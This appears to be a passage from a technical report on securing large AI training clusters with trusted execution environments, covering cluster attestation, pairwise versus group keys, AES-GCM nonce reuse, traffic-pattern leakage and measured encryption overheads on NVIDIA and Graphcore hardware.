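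The data companies encrypt their examples in advance, in frames of at most 1,024 bytes. Each frame includes a 16-byte number that identifies its stream and position, and a 16-byte authentication tag. The IPU calculates which number should come next and stops if it receives a different one, so the operator cannot repeat, skip or reorder authentic frames. The IPU can do this because its compiler fixes every data transfer before the job starts. A GPU takes its commands from software on the CPU during the run, so that software would have to enforce the order.

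Gradient exchange needs far more encryption. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows where encryption occurs in a ring all-reduce, the usual method for summing gradients. The accelerators form a ring, and each divides its gradients into as many chunks as there are accelerators. In every round, each accelerator encrypts one chunk for the next member and decrypts one from the previous member. With n accelerators, adding up the chunks takes n − 1 rounds and distributing the sums takes another n − 1, so 72 accelerators need 142 rounds of encryption and decryption per all-reduce. Each accelerator sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradients, which is always less than twice their size, so adding accelerators mainly increases the number of separate encrypted messages.

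Freshness is harder to guarantee for checkpoints. The IPU design numbers every restart and checkpoint and uses a new checkpoint key for each restart, so an IPU detects a checkpoint that someone has altered or that belongs to another IPU. But Vaswani and colleagues do not guarantee that a job resumes from the latest checkpoint, because that would require trusted permanent storage. An operator could restart the job from last week's checkpoint and discard a week of training.

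One solution is for the developer's key server to record the number of the newest checkpoint and release keys only for that one. If the server also approves only one restart at a time, the operator cannot secretly run two copies of the job from the same checkpoint. However, the server must be reachable whenever a node fails, which could happen often in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

A replacement node must go through admission, and the remaining nodes must stop accepting the old node's keys. The developer cannot tell whether the old node broke down or the operator removed it to attack it in a laboratory. Keeping spare nodes that have already passed attestation would shorten the interruption.

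Firmware updates complicate attestation because devices like the H100 and the IPU derive their attestation keys partly from the firmware, so an update changes the key and can invalidate its certificates. In the IPU design, each card also has a permanent identity key that signs the new key, and Graphcore would publish a certificate linking the old and new firmware. Vaswani and colleagues note that the updatable boot code has access to the permanent key, so a malicious version could certify itself as a good one. The main defence is Graphcore's signature on the firmware. Moving the key into unchangeable boot code would be a stronger defence, but the prototype does not do this.

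During a long run, an operator would probably update the nodes' firmware in batches. The developer then has to accept both the old and new versions until the last batch is finished, and must reject the old one after that. Otherwise the operator could leave a node on a version with a known flaw.

When training ends, the IPUs encrypt the final weights with a key that only the recipients named in the job can obtain. A recipient can be one of the parties or another TEE that will run the model.

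### Proving that the devices form one cluster

A verifier could check 10,000 accelerators individually and still approve the wrong cluster. Suppose the operator replaces one accelerator with a machine that records everything it receives. When the verifier sends its challenge, the machine forwards it to a genuine accelerator elsewhere and passes back the answer. The verifier collects 10,000 valid, recent reports, but one comes from an accelerator outside the job, and the recording machine receives the data meant for the accelerator it replaced.

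To prevent this, each accelerator can generate a key pair for the job and include the public key in its signed report. The other accelerators then set up encrypted connections using only public keys from verified reports. The recording machine can forward a report, but it cannot read what the others send without the matching private key.

The members also need to agree on who belongs to the cluster and how it is connected. A coordinating program, itself running in a TEE, can draw up a list M with the identity, public key and position of every device. Accelerators i and j then calculate their shared key as

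K = KDF(s, H(M), i, j)

where s is the secret from their Diffie–Hellman exchange, H(M) is a hash of the list, and KDF is a function that turns these inputs into a key. If the operator gives the two accelerators different lists, they calculate different keys and cannot communicate. Adding an extra member or connecting the wrong devices therefore breaks the job without revealing data.

How long an attestation report remains meaningful depends on the key it is tied to. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes reports tied to a single session from reports tied to a node's key, which the node replaces periodically. It places Apple's Private Cloud Compute in the second group. Someone who steals a node's key can intercept secrets meant for that node until the node replaces it. A cloud service session may last seconds, but a training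 session can last weeks, so a cluster would have to renew its keys and reports during the run even if it tied every report to a session.

Current products do not attest the whole topology. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested servers with eight B300 accelerators, which the host can divide into partitions of one, two, four or eight. The host also runs Fabric Manager, the software that sets up routes through the NVLink switches. A customer can verify the CPU's report and the accelerators' confidential mode, but the attestation cannot yet include the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the switches' routing tables.

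The importance of this gap depends on how the accelerators agree on their keys. If each one authenticates its peers directly, a false route can interrupt traffic or expose its volume, but the data stays encrypted. If the accelerators rely on Fabric Manager to identify their peers, a false configuration could be much more damaging.

Physical measurements could provide a separate check. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long different parts of a rented GPU took to reach different regions of its memory. On a B200, which consists of two dies, they found two groups of 74 processing units and a delay of 15.5 nanoseconds for crossing between the dies. The method needs neither the manufacturer's keys nor special privileges. It identifies a chip's type and approximate location but does not map the connections between thousands of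 chips. An operator who controls the machine may also be able to falsify the measurements.

The number of checks is manageable if the work is divided. An H100's report contains 64 records and comes with five certificates, so 10,000 accelerators would produce 640,000 records and 50,000 certificates. With eight accelerators per server, the cluster would have 1,250 servers. The confidential virtual machine in each server could check that server's accelerators, and the coordinator would check the virtual machines. If every accelerator had to check every other one, the cluster would need nearly 100 million checks.

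### Pairwise keys and group keys

A cluster can use a different key for every pair of accelerators or one key for a whole group. With a different key for every pair, n accelerators need n(n − 1)/2 keys, which is 2,556 for a rack of 72 and about 50 million for a cluster of 10,000.

Each accelerator can easily store 9,999 keys, which take up only about 320 KB at 32 bytes each. Using them at full speed is harder, because each encryption engine in the IPU holds 16 keys at a time and the compiler has to insert pauses to load others. Setting up the keys also takes 9,999 exchanges per accelerator, and a replacement accelerator has to go through all 9,999 again.

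Most pairs never need to communicate, though. In a fixed ring, each accelerator needs keys for only its two neighbours. In a more flexible arrangement, an accelerator could share keys with the 71 others in its rack and with the accelerator in the same position in every other rack. In a cluster of 139 racks, or 10,008 accelerators, each accelerator would then hold 209 keys. The cluster would need 1,045,836 keys in total, about 2% of the number needed if every pair shared a key.

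The choice between pairwise keys and a group key matters most when an attacker breaks into one member. With pairwise keys, the attacker obtains that member's 71 keys in a rack of 72, or 2.8% of the total, and only 0.02% in a cluster of 10,000. With a group key, the attacker can decrypt all of the group's traffic, including any recorded since the last key change. The attacker can also impersonate any other member, because all members use the same key to calculate authentication tags. Removing the compromised member from a group requires giving every other member a new key.

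However, pairwise keys protect the model less than these percentages suggest. If every accelerator has a full copy of the model, an attacker who breaks into one can steal all the weights. If the developer has divided the layers among accelerators, each holds only some of the weights, and pairwise keys keep the attacker from getting the rest. In either case, a compromised accelerator can still contribute false gradients under its own identity.

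Group keys save work in the second half of a ring all-reduce, when the accelerators pass finished sums around. With pairwise keys, as Lee and colleagues describe, each accelerator in the middle has to decrypt a chunk and encrypt it again for the next accelerator. With a group key, it could forward the ciphertext unchanged. A reasonable compromise is to give each small group that frequently exchanges data its own key and change that key often. Researchers are still working on how to set up such groups. *GroupTEE*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, addresses secure channels for groups of TEEs that do not trust one another.

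### AES-GCM and the danger of repeated nonces

Both the H100 and the IPU use AES-GCM to encrypt and authenticate traffic. The sender gives each message a nonce, a number that it must use only once with a given key. AES turns the key, the nonce and a block counter into a stream of random-looking bits S, which the sender combines with the plaintext P by exclusive-or (⊕) to get the ciphertext C = P ⊕ S.

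If the sender repeats a nonce, it produces the same stream for two messages. An eavesdropper who combines the ciphertexts gets

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Vaswani and colleagues call nonce reuse "catastrophic". If two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel out the keystream. If they know or can guess one message, such as a block of zeros, they can then recover the other. A value derived from the nonce normally masks each authentication tag, but this value also cancels out when the nonce repeats. The attacker can then solve for the secret authentication value and forge messages.

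Choosing nonces at random is simplest, but it fails at the speed of a scale-up network. With 96-bit nonces, the probability of at least one repeat among q messages is about q²/2⁹⁷. The usual limit is 2³² messages per key, which keeps the probability near one in 8.6 billion. An accelerator that sends 900 GB/s in 4 KB messages sends about 220 million messages per second and reaches the limit in about 20 seconds. At that rate, 72 accelerators sharing one group key would reach it in 0.27 seconds.

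A counter avoids the problem, since it does not repeat until it runs out. At the same speed, a 64-bit counter would last more than 2,600 years. In a group, each sender can put a unique ID in the nonce's remaining 32 bits so that no two senders produce the same one.

Using counters as nonces is dangerous after a crash, because a node that restarts its counter at zero with its old key will repeat every nonce. The IPU design avoids this for checkpoints by changing the key at each restart. A cluster would need to do the same for its network traffic, and also change keys while the job is running. NVIDIA's August 2025 software could not yet change keys during a job in Hopper's eight-accelerator mode.

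### Network cards with direct memory access

In ordinary clusters, network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA) to move gradients from one server's memory to another's without involving either CPU. GPUDirect extends this access to the accelerators' memory, but it is unavailable in protected mode. There are three ways to replace it.

The approach that works on current hardware is to send all traffic between servers through the confidential virtual machine. The accelerator encrypts the gradients for the CPU, which decrypts them, encrypts them again for the other server and passes them to the network card. The card handles only ciphertext, but the CPU becomes a bottleneck. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), encrypted transfers between the CPU and one B200 ran at about 10 GB/s. Blackwell Ultra racks use network cards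 that can carry 800 gigabits, or 100 GB, per second, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026).

Alternatively, the card could join the trusted computing base through trusted I/O and get access to private memory. It would then need its own attestation, and a flaw in its firmware could expose the gradients. Some of these cards are complex computers, such as NVIDIA's BlueField-4, which has a 64-core CPU. The cards would also have to encrypt the traffic between servers, since trusted I/O protects only the connection inside each server.

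The accelerator could also encrypt data before the network card collects it. This keeps the card out of the trusted computing base, although the card still needs addresses and lengths to deliver the data. A malicious card could drop or replay messages, but the receiving accelerator would detect a replay from the counter. The IPU's engines encrypt PCIe traffic at its full speed of 32 GB/s, but a current accelerator would need to encrypt several times as much. It would also have to manage keys for remote accelerators as well as for its own CPU.

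Published work on NVIDIA systems has not tested any of these approaches for training across servers. Yin and Wang leave InfiniBand, RDMA and trusted I/O to future studies, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between nodes. The rack-wide protection that NVIDIA claims for Vera Rubin would not fill this gap, because a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have 139 such racks, and most of the devices would need the scale-out network to reach one another.

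### Switches that add gradients

Some switches can add the gradients themselves. Each accelerator then sends its gradients once and receives the total, which takes about half the traffic of a large ring. StorageReview reports that NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch has built-in computing for collective operations.

A switch cannot add gradients while they are encrypted with AES-GCM, because the sum of two ciphertexts is meaningless and no authentication tag will match it. The switch must decrypt the gradients first, so it needs the keys, its own attestation and a package that resists physical attack as well as an accelerator's does. A cluster that excludes the switch from the trusted computing base has to add the gradients in the accelerators. NVIDIA advertises both encrypted links and in-switch computing for Vera Rubin, so either the switches handle plaintext or the two features do not work together.

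Asad and Grunseid report that Blackwell's confidential mode already blocks a related feature, multicast, so a fast all-reduce routine that depends on it has to use a slower path. In multicast, an NVLink switch copies one message to several accelerators. A likely reason for the block is that those accelerators could decrypt the same ciphertext only if they shared a key.

The accelerators could instead hide their gradients with random numbers that add up to zero. Each accelerator adds its random number to its gradient, and the random numbers cancel out when the switch adds the results. This works exactly for whole numbers within a fixed range, but training normally uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding would spoil the cancellation. This method also does not detect a switch that reports a false total. More general methods of computing on encrypted data are orders of magnitude slower than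 TEEs, according to Vaswani and colleagues.

### Schedulers and profiling tools

The scheduler decides which machines run a job. In *If it's shared, it's vulnerable* (Kaiser, 2026), an NVIDIA engineer points out that no customer's attestation covers the scheduler or the rest of the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that manages many clusters. Confidential containers protect the contents of the virtual machine's memory, but according to Kaiser they do not protect network traffic, storage access patterns, service credentials or timing data.

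A hostile scheduler can choose which tenants share hardware with a job, even though it cannot read the job's encrypted gradients. Kaiser cites TDXRay, a 2026 attack in which another tenant reconstructed a language model's prompt by watching a shared CPU cache. The scheduler can also send a job to the one server where the operator has installed an interposer, and checking that the job runs on genuine devices does not prevent this.

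Kaiser recommends giving each customer separate machines and a separate control plane. Large training runs usually occupy whole servers anyway, so separate machines should add little to their cost. This separation removes attacks by other customers, but Kaiser leaves physical access as the provider's responsibility, so a developer who distrusts the provider is still exposed to physical attack.

Engineers also lose tools that help them keep a cluster running efficiently. In confidential mode, NVIDIA restricts the timers that measure individual operations on the accelerator, because precise timing can leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid found that one timing function could return negative values, which misleads software that times several versions of an operation to choose the fastest. NVIDIA's Nsight profiler still runs but does not trace work on the accelerator. Developers can time whole steps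 with an ordinary clock, but this gives them less help in finding out why a step was slow.

A slowdown on one accelerator matters more as the cluster grows, because it can hold up every other accelerator in an all-reduce. In one early test, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% slowdown for a workload whose true slowdown was 2%, because previous programs had left the accelerator in a bad state. They restarted the system before each measurement to avoid this. In a cluster, an accelerator in such a state could slow down thousands of others.

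### What prototypes have shown

Graphcore included the IPU extensions in its GC200 chip, which has 1,472 cores and about 900 MB of memory on the die. The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip. A separate microcontroller on the circuit board serves as the root of trust, and four AES-GCM engines handle the PCIe traffic. In trusted mode, the host can no longer access the IPU's memory or configuration.

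Vaswani and colleagues trained three small image-recognition models on 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Protection increased the training time of the largest model by 3%, from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds, but that of the smallest by 58%. The abstract's figure of "less than 5%" therefore applies only to longer jobs. The team attributed almost all of the extra time to loading keys into the encryption engines, which takes up a smaller share of the total as training gets longer.

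The prototype used one IPU at reduced speed. Its links to other IPUs were unencrypted, and an attacker with physical access could intercept keys passing between the microcontroller and the IPU. The team proposed encrypting the links and moving the root of trust onto the chip in later generations. They had not yet implemented secure restarts from checkpoints or the hash check on the program after decryption. The experiment is good evidence that encryption hardware can be small and fast, but the design for a cluster has not been built.

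*GPU Travelling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of how several organisations can train one model without showing each other their data. NVIDIA's H100 can belong to only one confidential virtual machine at a time and normally resets when it moves to another, which would erase the model. Zhao and colleagues changed the open-source driver and built a virtual switch for the PCIe connection so that the H100 could move between virtual machines and keep its memory. Each organisation loads its data directly into the accelerator, then hands the accelerator back to an independent virtual machine that runs the training. The system wipes the previous organisation's data and changes the keys so that the next organisation cannot read that data.

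Loading 512 MiB of data this way was 4.5 to more than 1,100 times faster than sending it over an encrypted network connection, depending on the network's speed. The method requires every organisation's virtual machine to have a PCIe connection to the same accelerator, so it can't work across data centres. Its threat model also excludes hardware attacks and side channels. It is relevant to clusters mainly because a protected accelerator can change owners without a full reset if the software manages the keys correctly. This might help when replacing a failed server.

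HETEE (2020), an older proposal, protects standard accelerators by putting them in a tamper-resistant chassis with servers, a PCIe switch and a security controller. The controller handles attestation and encrypted connections to the outside. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that this requires no changes to the chips. Links inside the chassis can carry plaintext, so switches that add gradients can work on unencrypted data. But a breach of the chassis would expose all of that plaintext, and traffic between racks still needs encryption.

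### Egan's list of gaps

In the 2025 talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Shannon Egan of Deep Science Ventures, who also works with the UK's research funding agency ARIA, asked security researchers to help develop the missing pieces, which include efficient attestation and key management, secure interconnects, and protection of the accelerators' memory. Egan said companies will not adopt solutions unless they preserve performance and work with existing code. Egan also said chip makers and cloud providers have developed their protocols with little outside input.

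Encrypted NVLink between Blackwell accelerators has since partly closed the gap in interconnect protection, but the gap remains in the scale-out network. Attestation covers individual devices well but the connections between them poorly. The H100 still stores data in HBM as plaintext.

Egan's requirement that existing code keep working also conflicts with some of the strongest protections. For example, the IPU can detect reordered data because its compiler controls every transfer, but GPU programmers are used to much more freedom.

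### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the contents of messages but leaves their size, timing, source and destination visible. In training, these patterns closely follow the model's structure. Suppose 72 accelerators each hold a full copy of a 1-billion-weight model and use two bytes per gradient. In a ring all-reduce, each sends 2 × 71/72 × 2 GB, or about 3.94 GB, per training step. An observer who knows the number of accelerators and the gradient format can calculate the number of weights from that volume.

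The size of a checkpoint also reveals the number of weights. The common training recipe uses 16 bytes per weight, and a checkpoint can omit the two bytes for the gradient and store the other 14. A 980 GB checkpoint therefore suggests a model with 70 billion weights. The interval between bursts of traffic shows how long each step takes, and counting the steps gives an estimate of the total computation. Lee and colleagues found that larger models also tend to split their gradients into more separate all-reduce operations, so the number of bursts is another clue to the model's size.

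Vaswani and colleagues accept this kind of leak. They write that an observer of the IPU's PCIe traffic could learn the size and number of the batches but not their contents, and that power use and step times reveal little about typical jobs. They base this judgement on the IPU's fixed schedule and did not test it with an attack.

Mixture-of-experts models may leak more. They send each piece of text to a few specialised parts called experts, which often sit on different accelerators. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, has 384 experts and uses eight at a time, according to StorageReview. The choice of experts depends on the text, so the amount of traffic between accelerators varies with the training data. An observer might be able to infer what kind of text the model is processing, but recovering the text itself would be much harder because each message combines many pieces.

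Sending messages of a fixed size at fixed times would hide most of these patterns. Accelerators would have to send dummy data whenever they had nothing to exchange, and hold real data until the next slot. Developers who only want to protect the weights and the data will probably accept the leak, since it exposes neither directly. Those who also want to conceal the size of a model or the scale of a run would have to send the extra traffic.

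## Measured cost of encrypting traffic between accelerators

Accelerators in a training run exchange data at every step, so encryption that slows the exchange can slow the whole run. The two main published measurements of this slowdown differ widely. Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, found that training on four accelerators took 8.68 times as long on average with encrypted links, and 41.6 times as long for one model. Asad and Grunseid, at the company Confidential.ai, found that training took 11–13% longer in two of their tests on eight accelerators and 24% longer in a third. Most of the gap is probably because Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption in software, while Asad and Grunseid used the encryption hardware in Blackwell's NVLink.

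### How much data a ring all-reduce encrypts

A ring all-reduce among N accelerators takes 2(N − 1) steps, half to add up the chunks of gradients and half to distribute the sums. In total, each accelerator sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradients.

A model with 40 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient produces 80 GB of gradients. With eight accelerators, the all-reduce splits these into 10 GB chunks, and each accelerator sends one chunk in each of 14 steps. Each accelerator therefore sends 140 GB and receives the same amount. On encrypted links, it has to encrypt and authenticate everything it sends, then check and decrypt everything it receives.

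This model's training state takes 640 GB at the usual 16 bytes per weight, which is more than one B200 can hold. Developers can divide the state among the accelerators, but this does not necessarily reduce the traffic. In one common method, each accelerator sums the gradients for its own eighth of the weights, updates those weights and sends the new values to the others. The first seven steps then carry gradients and the last seven carry weights, so the total is still 140 GB.

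Communication between accelerators lengthens a training step only when it is exposed, meaning that the accelerators have nothing to calculate while it happens. They calculate gradients layer by layer, and they can send the gradients of finished layers while they work on the next.

### Emulated encryption

Lee and colleagues trained six fairly small models with data parallelism, in which every accelerator has a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. The models were two ResNet image-recognition models, two BERT language models and two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The training software, PyTorch, collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. One training step needed five all-reduces for the smaller ResNet and 142 for GPT-2-XL.

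In a ring all-reduce across N accelerators, each one performs 4(N − 1) cryptographic operations, two for each step of the ring. With four accelerators, that comes to 60 operations per training step for the smallest ResNet and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL. Encryption made training take 3.29 times as long for the smallest ResNet and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight accelerators, the average slowdown rose to 16 times and GPT-2-XL's reached 81.8 times, with encryption and authentication taking up 98.8% of its training step.

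In a tuning test on GPT-2-XL, using larger buckets reduced the number of transfers per step from 145 to nine at the best setting. Protecting each larger transfer added 1.6 times as much overhead, so the total overhead of protection fell by about 90%. Doubling the bucket size again saved only one more transfer and greatly increased the overhead of each. With the best setting, GPT-2-XL still took 1.62 times as long as without encryption on two accelerators and 3.03 times as long on four. The figures for four accelerators are not quite consistent. Lee and colleagues report that the larger buckets made encrypted training 7.31 times faster, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3.03-fold.

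The team had to emulate the encryption because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported confidential training on several accelerators in one virtual machine. They wrote their own AES-GCM programs and ran them on the accelerators' general computing cores. Authentication was especially awkward. AES-GCM calculates its tag by taking each block of ciphertext Xᵢ in turn and computing

Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Xᵢ) · H

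where H is a secret value derived from the key. Each result depends on the previous one, which suits a GPU badly because it gets its speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. Lee and colleagues therefore split each message into many shorter chains and authenticated them in parallel. Dedicated circuits have another option, since the formula expands into a sum of terms that they can calculate side by side.

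Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against the real confidential mode of a single H100. Emulated training times were within 16% and 13% of the real times for the two ResNets, and differed by 1.3% on average for the language models. But a single accelerator exchanges data only with the CPU, so this check did not test whether the emulation resembles encryption on NVLink.

The slowdowns do not apply to Blackwell, whose NVLink encrypts traffic in dedicated hardware. They are more relevant to Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode, where NVLink carries plaintext. A developer who did not trust those links would have to encrypt the gradients in software, which Lee and colleagues' results suggest would be too slow for most training.

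### Hardware encryption on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight B200s. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and again with it off, using the same accelerators and data. Their training tests used two models the company had built itself, a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one, which uses every weight to process every piece of text.

| Model | Number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown |
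|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights | bf16 (two bytes) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights | Delayed FP8 (one byte) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | Not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

In a training run that would otherwise last 90 days, a 13% slowdown adds about 12 days and a 24% slowdown about 22 days.

Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10–13%, but this range excludes their FP8 result, which was worse. They attribute the worse result to FP8 shortening the step, so that communication takes up a larger share of it. Their own timings contradict this, because the FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step even without protection. Delayed FP8 chooses the scale of its numbers from values recorded in earlier steps, which the accelerators have to collect and compare. A more likely explanation is that this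 adds many small operations, which the fixed overhead of encryption affects most.

Asad and Grunseid measured how confidential mode affects two fixed delays. The CPU starts each piece of work on an accelerator by submitting a kernel, a small program, and in confidential mode it has to send the command over an encrypted channel. This raised the submission time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. When all eight accelerators belonged to one virtual machine, each submission took about 31 microseconds. The delay when one accelerator writes a small amount of data to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

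Software can avoid many of the submissions. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. Asad and Grunseid then recorded the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can submit as a single command, and the step took 1.04 times as long. They designed the test to resemble a language model generating text, so it does not measure how much a training program would gain.

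Encryption also reduces link bandwidth. In tests on four of the B200s, transfers by the copy engines lost 11–12% of their bandwidth and transfers by the computing cores lost about 18%. The rate for all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of almost 16%. The rate for all-to-all, the exchange that mixture-of-experts models use, fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, a loss of 13%. Asad and Grunseid describe both losses as 10%, which is less than these rates imply.

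The paper comes from a company that works in confidential computing and benefits if customers think its overhead is low. It does report unfavourable results, including losses of 34–39% for a common text-generation program not adapted to confidential mode, and it includes enough raw figures for readers to find the errors above. But its training results don't show how much repeated runs varied, and single runs in its text-generation tests varied by about two percentage points.

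### What lost bandwidth does to a training step

A simple model can test whether slower links explain the results. Suppose a step takes one unit of time without protection, and exposed communication makes up a share f of it. If encryption reduces bandwidth by a fraction d, the same transfers take 1/(1 − d) times as long. The new step takes (1 − f) + f/(1 − d), so it is longer by

f · d/(1 − d)

Encryption reduced the all-reduce rate from 185 to 156 GB/s, so d is 0.157 and communication takes 18.6% longer (d/(1 − d) = 0.186). A program that spends 10% of its step on exposed communication would therefore slow down by 1.9%.

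The bf16 program would have to spend about 71% of its step on exposed communication to slow down by 13%. If bandwidth fell by the stated 10%, that share would have to be about 119%, which is impossible.

Even the 71% figure is hard to believe. Asad and Grunseid report that each accelerator averaged 627 trillion calculations per second without protection. If it could calculate during only 29% of the step, it must have averaged almost 2,200 trillion per second during that time, or about 97% of the B200's rated peak for bf16. Real training programs usually fall well short of that peak.

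The 24% slowdown with FP8 is even harder to explain through bandwidth, because exposed communication would have to take up 130% of the step. Even if the program did nothing but communicate, and every transfer suffered the largest bandwidth loss that Asad and Grunseid measured, the slowdown would be only 22%. Unless eight accelerators lose more bandwidth than the four they tested, fixed delays must have contributed.

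The model can include these delays. If a step of length T contains m small operations that each hold up the program by an extra time ℓ, it becomes longer by

f · d/(1 − d) + mℓ/T

As an illustration, suppose exposed communication took up 30% of the bf16 step. Lost bandwidth would then slow the step by 5.6%, leaving about 1.07 seconds unexplained. About 35,000 submissions, each delayed by 31 microseconds, would account for that time, or one every 0.4 milliseconds. This is plausible for a program that repeatedly passes data through dozens of layers, but Asad and Grunseid did not publish the number of submissions. The CPU can also submit work in advance while the accelerator is busy, in which case the delay does not lengthen the step.

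Measuring f directly would help settle the question. NVIDIA's profiler cannot trace the accelerator in confidential mode, but f describes the unprotected program, so a developer can measure it with confidential mode off. The cause matters because developers can remove many fixed delays by combining small operations, while lost bandwidth is a property of the hardware.

### Why the two studies disagree

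Lee and colleagues' results have little to do with encrypted links, as the GPT-2-XL measurements show. Without encryption, exchanging gradients took at most 2.6% of a training step. With emulated encryption, the step took 41.6 times as long, so the emulation added roughly 1,500 times as much time as the transfers had taken. On Blackwell, by contrast, encryption made an all-reduce take only 1.19 times as long.

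Blackwell's bandwidth loss would slow GPT-2-XL training by at most 0.5%. Latency would add more. Each training step involves 142 all-reduces of six communication steps each, and an extra 10.8 microseconds per communication step adds about 9 milliseconds in total. Unprotected training steps took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds in Lee and colleagues' two-accelerator tests, so this would add 1–5%. The estimate is rough because it combines measurements from different machines, but it suggests that hardware encryption would slow their worst case by a few per cent instead of fortyfold.

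The choice of workload made the emulation look worse. GPT-2-XL left so little free memory that each accelerator could process only one example per step, so it had to exchange about 6 GB of gradients after very little calculation. The ResNets processed 1,024 images per accelerator in each step and slowed down much less. Asad and Grunseid's dense model also spent much longer calculating, with steps of about 14 seconds.

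The two studies have no workload in common. Lee and colleagues mainly tested data parallelism, while Asad and Grunseid tested two other ways of dividing a model. Data-parallel training on B200s with and without encryption would be a fairer comparison. Verma and Drean (2026) searched for earlier measurements before publishing their own benchmarks of Hopper and Blackwell in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They found only one paper on several Hopper accelerators, and it relied on an emulated driver. Their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models in TEEs for customers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

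### How the cost depends on dividing the model

Data parallelism should suit encrypted links fairly well, because most of the gradient exchange can overlap with calculation. A developer can also process more examples before each exchange, which reduces f. A few large transfers are better than many small ones, even if this means less overlap. When Lee and colleagues arranged the accelerators as a tree instead of a ring for the all-reduce, training took 1.81 times as long on average. Accelerators in the middle of the tree had to decrypt data from two others and encrypt the sum for a third, while the rest waited.

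In fully sharded data parallelism, the accelerators divide the weights among themselves and collect them as needed. Lee and colleagues found that encryption made training GPT-2-XL on two accelerators 21% slower with this method, compared with 62% slower with ordinary data parallelism at its best bucket size. They attribute the difference to each exchange involving only part of the model. However, the sharded method normally moves more data in total, because the accelerators collect the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. The number of exchanges may matter more, since the sharded program needed only five per training step.

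Tensor parallelism is less suited to encrypted links. It splits the arithmetic of each layer among several accelerators, which must combine their results before continuing. Most of this communication does not overlap with computation. Asad and Grunseid's dense model used tensor parallelism across all eight accelerators, so its 13% slowdown may be near the upper end of the range for large bf16 models within one server.

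Their tests of text generation support this, although they compared different models. One model split its attention calculation, which relates each piece of text to the others, between two accelerators, and its slowdown grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as the input became eight times longer. The slowdown of the other model, which did not split this calculation, fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. In another test, splitting a model across four accelerators instead of eight cut the slowdown from about 3% to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed.

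Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model trained 11% more slowly with encryption. It used expert parallelism, which puts a model's experts on different accelerators, so the accelerators had to exchange text and results with one another, often in small messages. Asad and Grunseid still conclude that encryption barely slows expert parallelism, which may be true for generating long texts. They also judge that it barely slows pipeline parallelism, in which each accelerator handles a few consecutive layers and passes its results only to the next one. That judgement is reasonable, but they published no test of it.

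### Figures from NVIDIA and larger systems

NVIDIA advertises much smaller slowdowns, but it measured only inference, the use of a finished model. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance for a server with B300 accelerators. The detailed results show performance losses of 1.0–7.5%, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. Inference involves no gradients, so these results provide little evidence about training.

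For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" across a rack of 72 accelerators but gives no measurements. NVIDIA puts the bandwidth of the new NVLink at 3.6 TB/s per accelerator, but more bandwidth does not shorten fixed delays. If each of the 142 steps in a ring of 72 accelerators still took an extra 10.8 microseconds, an all-reduce would take 1.5 milliseconds longer, ten times the increase for a ring of eight. That would hardly affect an 80 GB all-reduce, but it would badly slow a program that needs thousands of small ones. NVIDIA may have reduced the delay in the new hardware, and developers can use arrangements with fewer steps than a ring.

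Neither Lee and colleagues nor Asad and Grunseid measured training across several servers, where encryption could slow training much more. On current hardware, gradients for another server have to pass through the CPU at about 10 GB/s per accelerator, and only one CPU core at a time handles encryption for each accelerator. Using more threads did not help, and with 16 threads the transfer rate to the accelerator fell to 5.4 GB/s.

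Suppose the accelerators in each server training the 40-billion-parameter model first add up their gradients over NVLink, so that each holds a 10 GB chunk of the server's total. Each accelerator then combines its chunk with those of its counterparts in the other servers, which in a large ring means sending almost 20 GB. This would take 0.2 seconds through a 100 GB/s network card but about two seconds through the CPU connection. If none of the transfer overlapped with calculation, a 14-second step would take about 13% longer, not counting the time added by encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid also report a rate of only 3.5 GB/s from the CPU to the accelerator in another test, which would make the step about 40% longer.

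## Laboratory attacks on memory buses and attestation keys

Before accelerators could encrypt their connection to the CPU, someone who recorded the traffic on it could copy a whole model. NVIDIA's protected modes now prevent this, but anyone who can open the server can still reach the CPU's main memory. Four attacks published since December 2024 show that encrypting this memory is not enough to secure it. In the latest, TEE.fail, researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to steal a key that Intel's attestation depends on.

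### Models rebuilt from PCIe traffic

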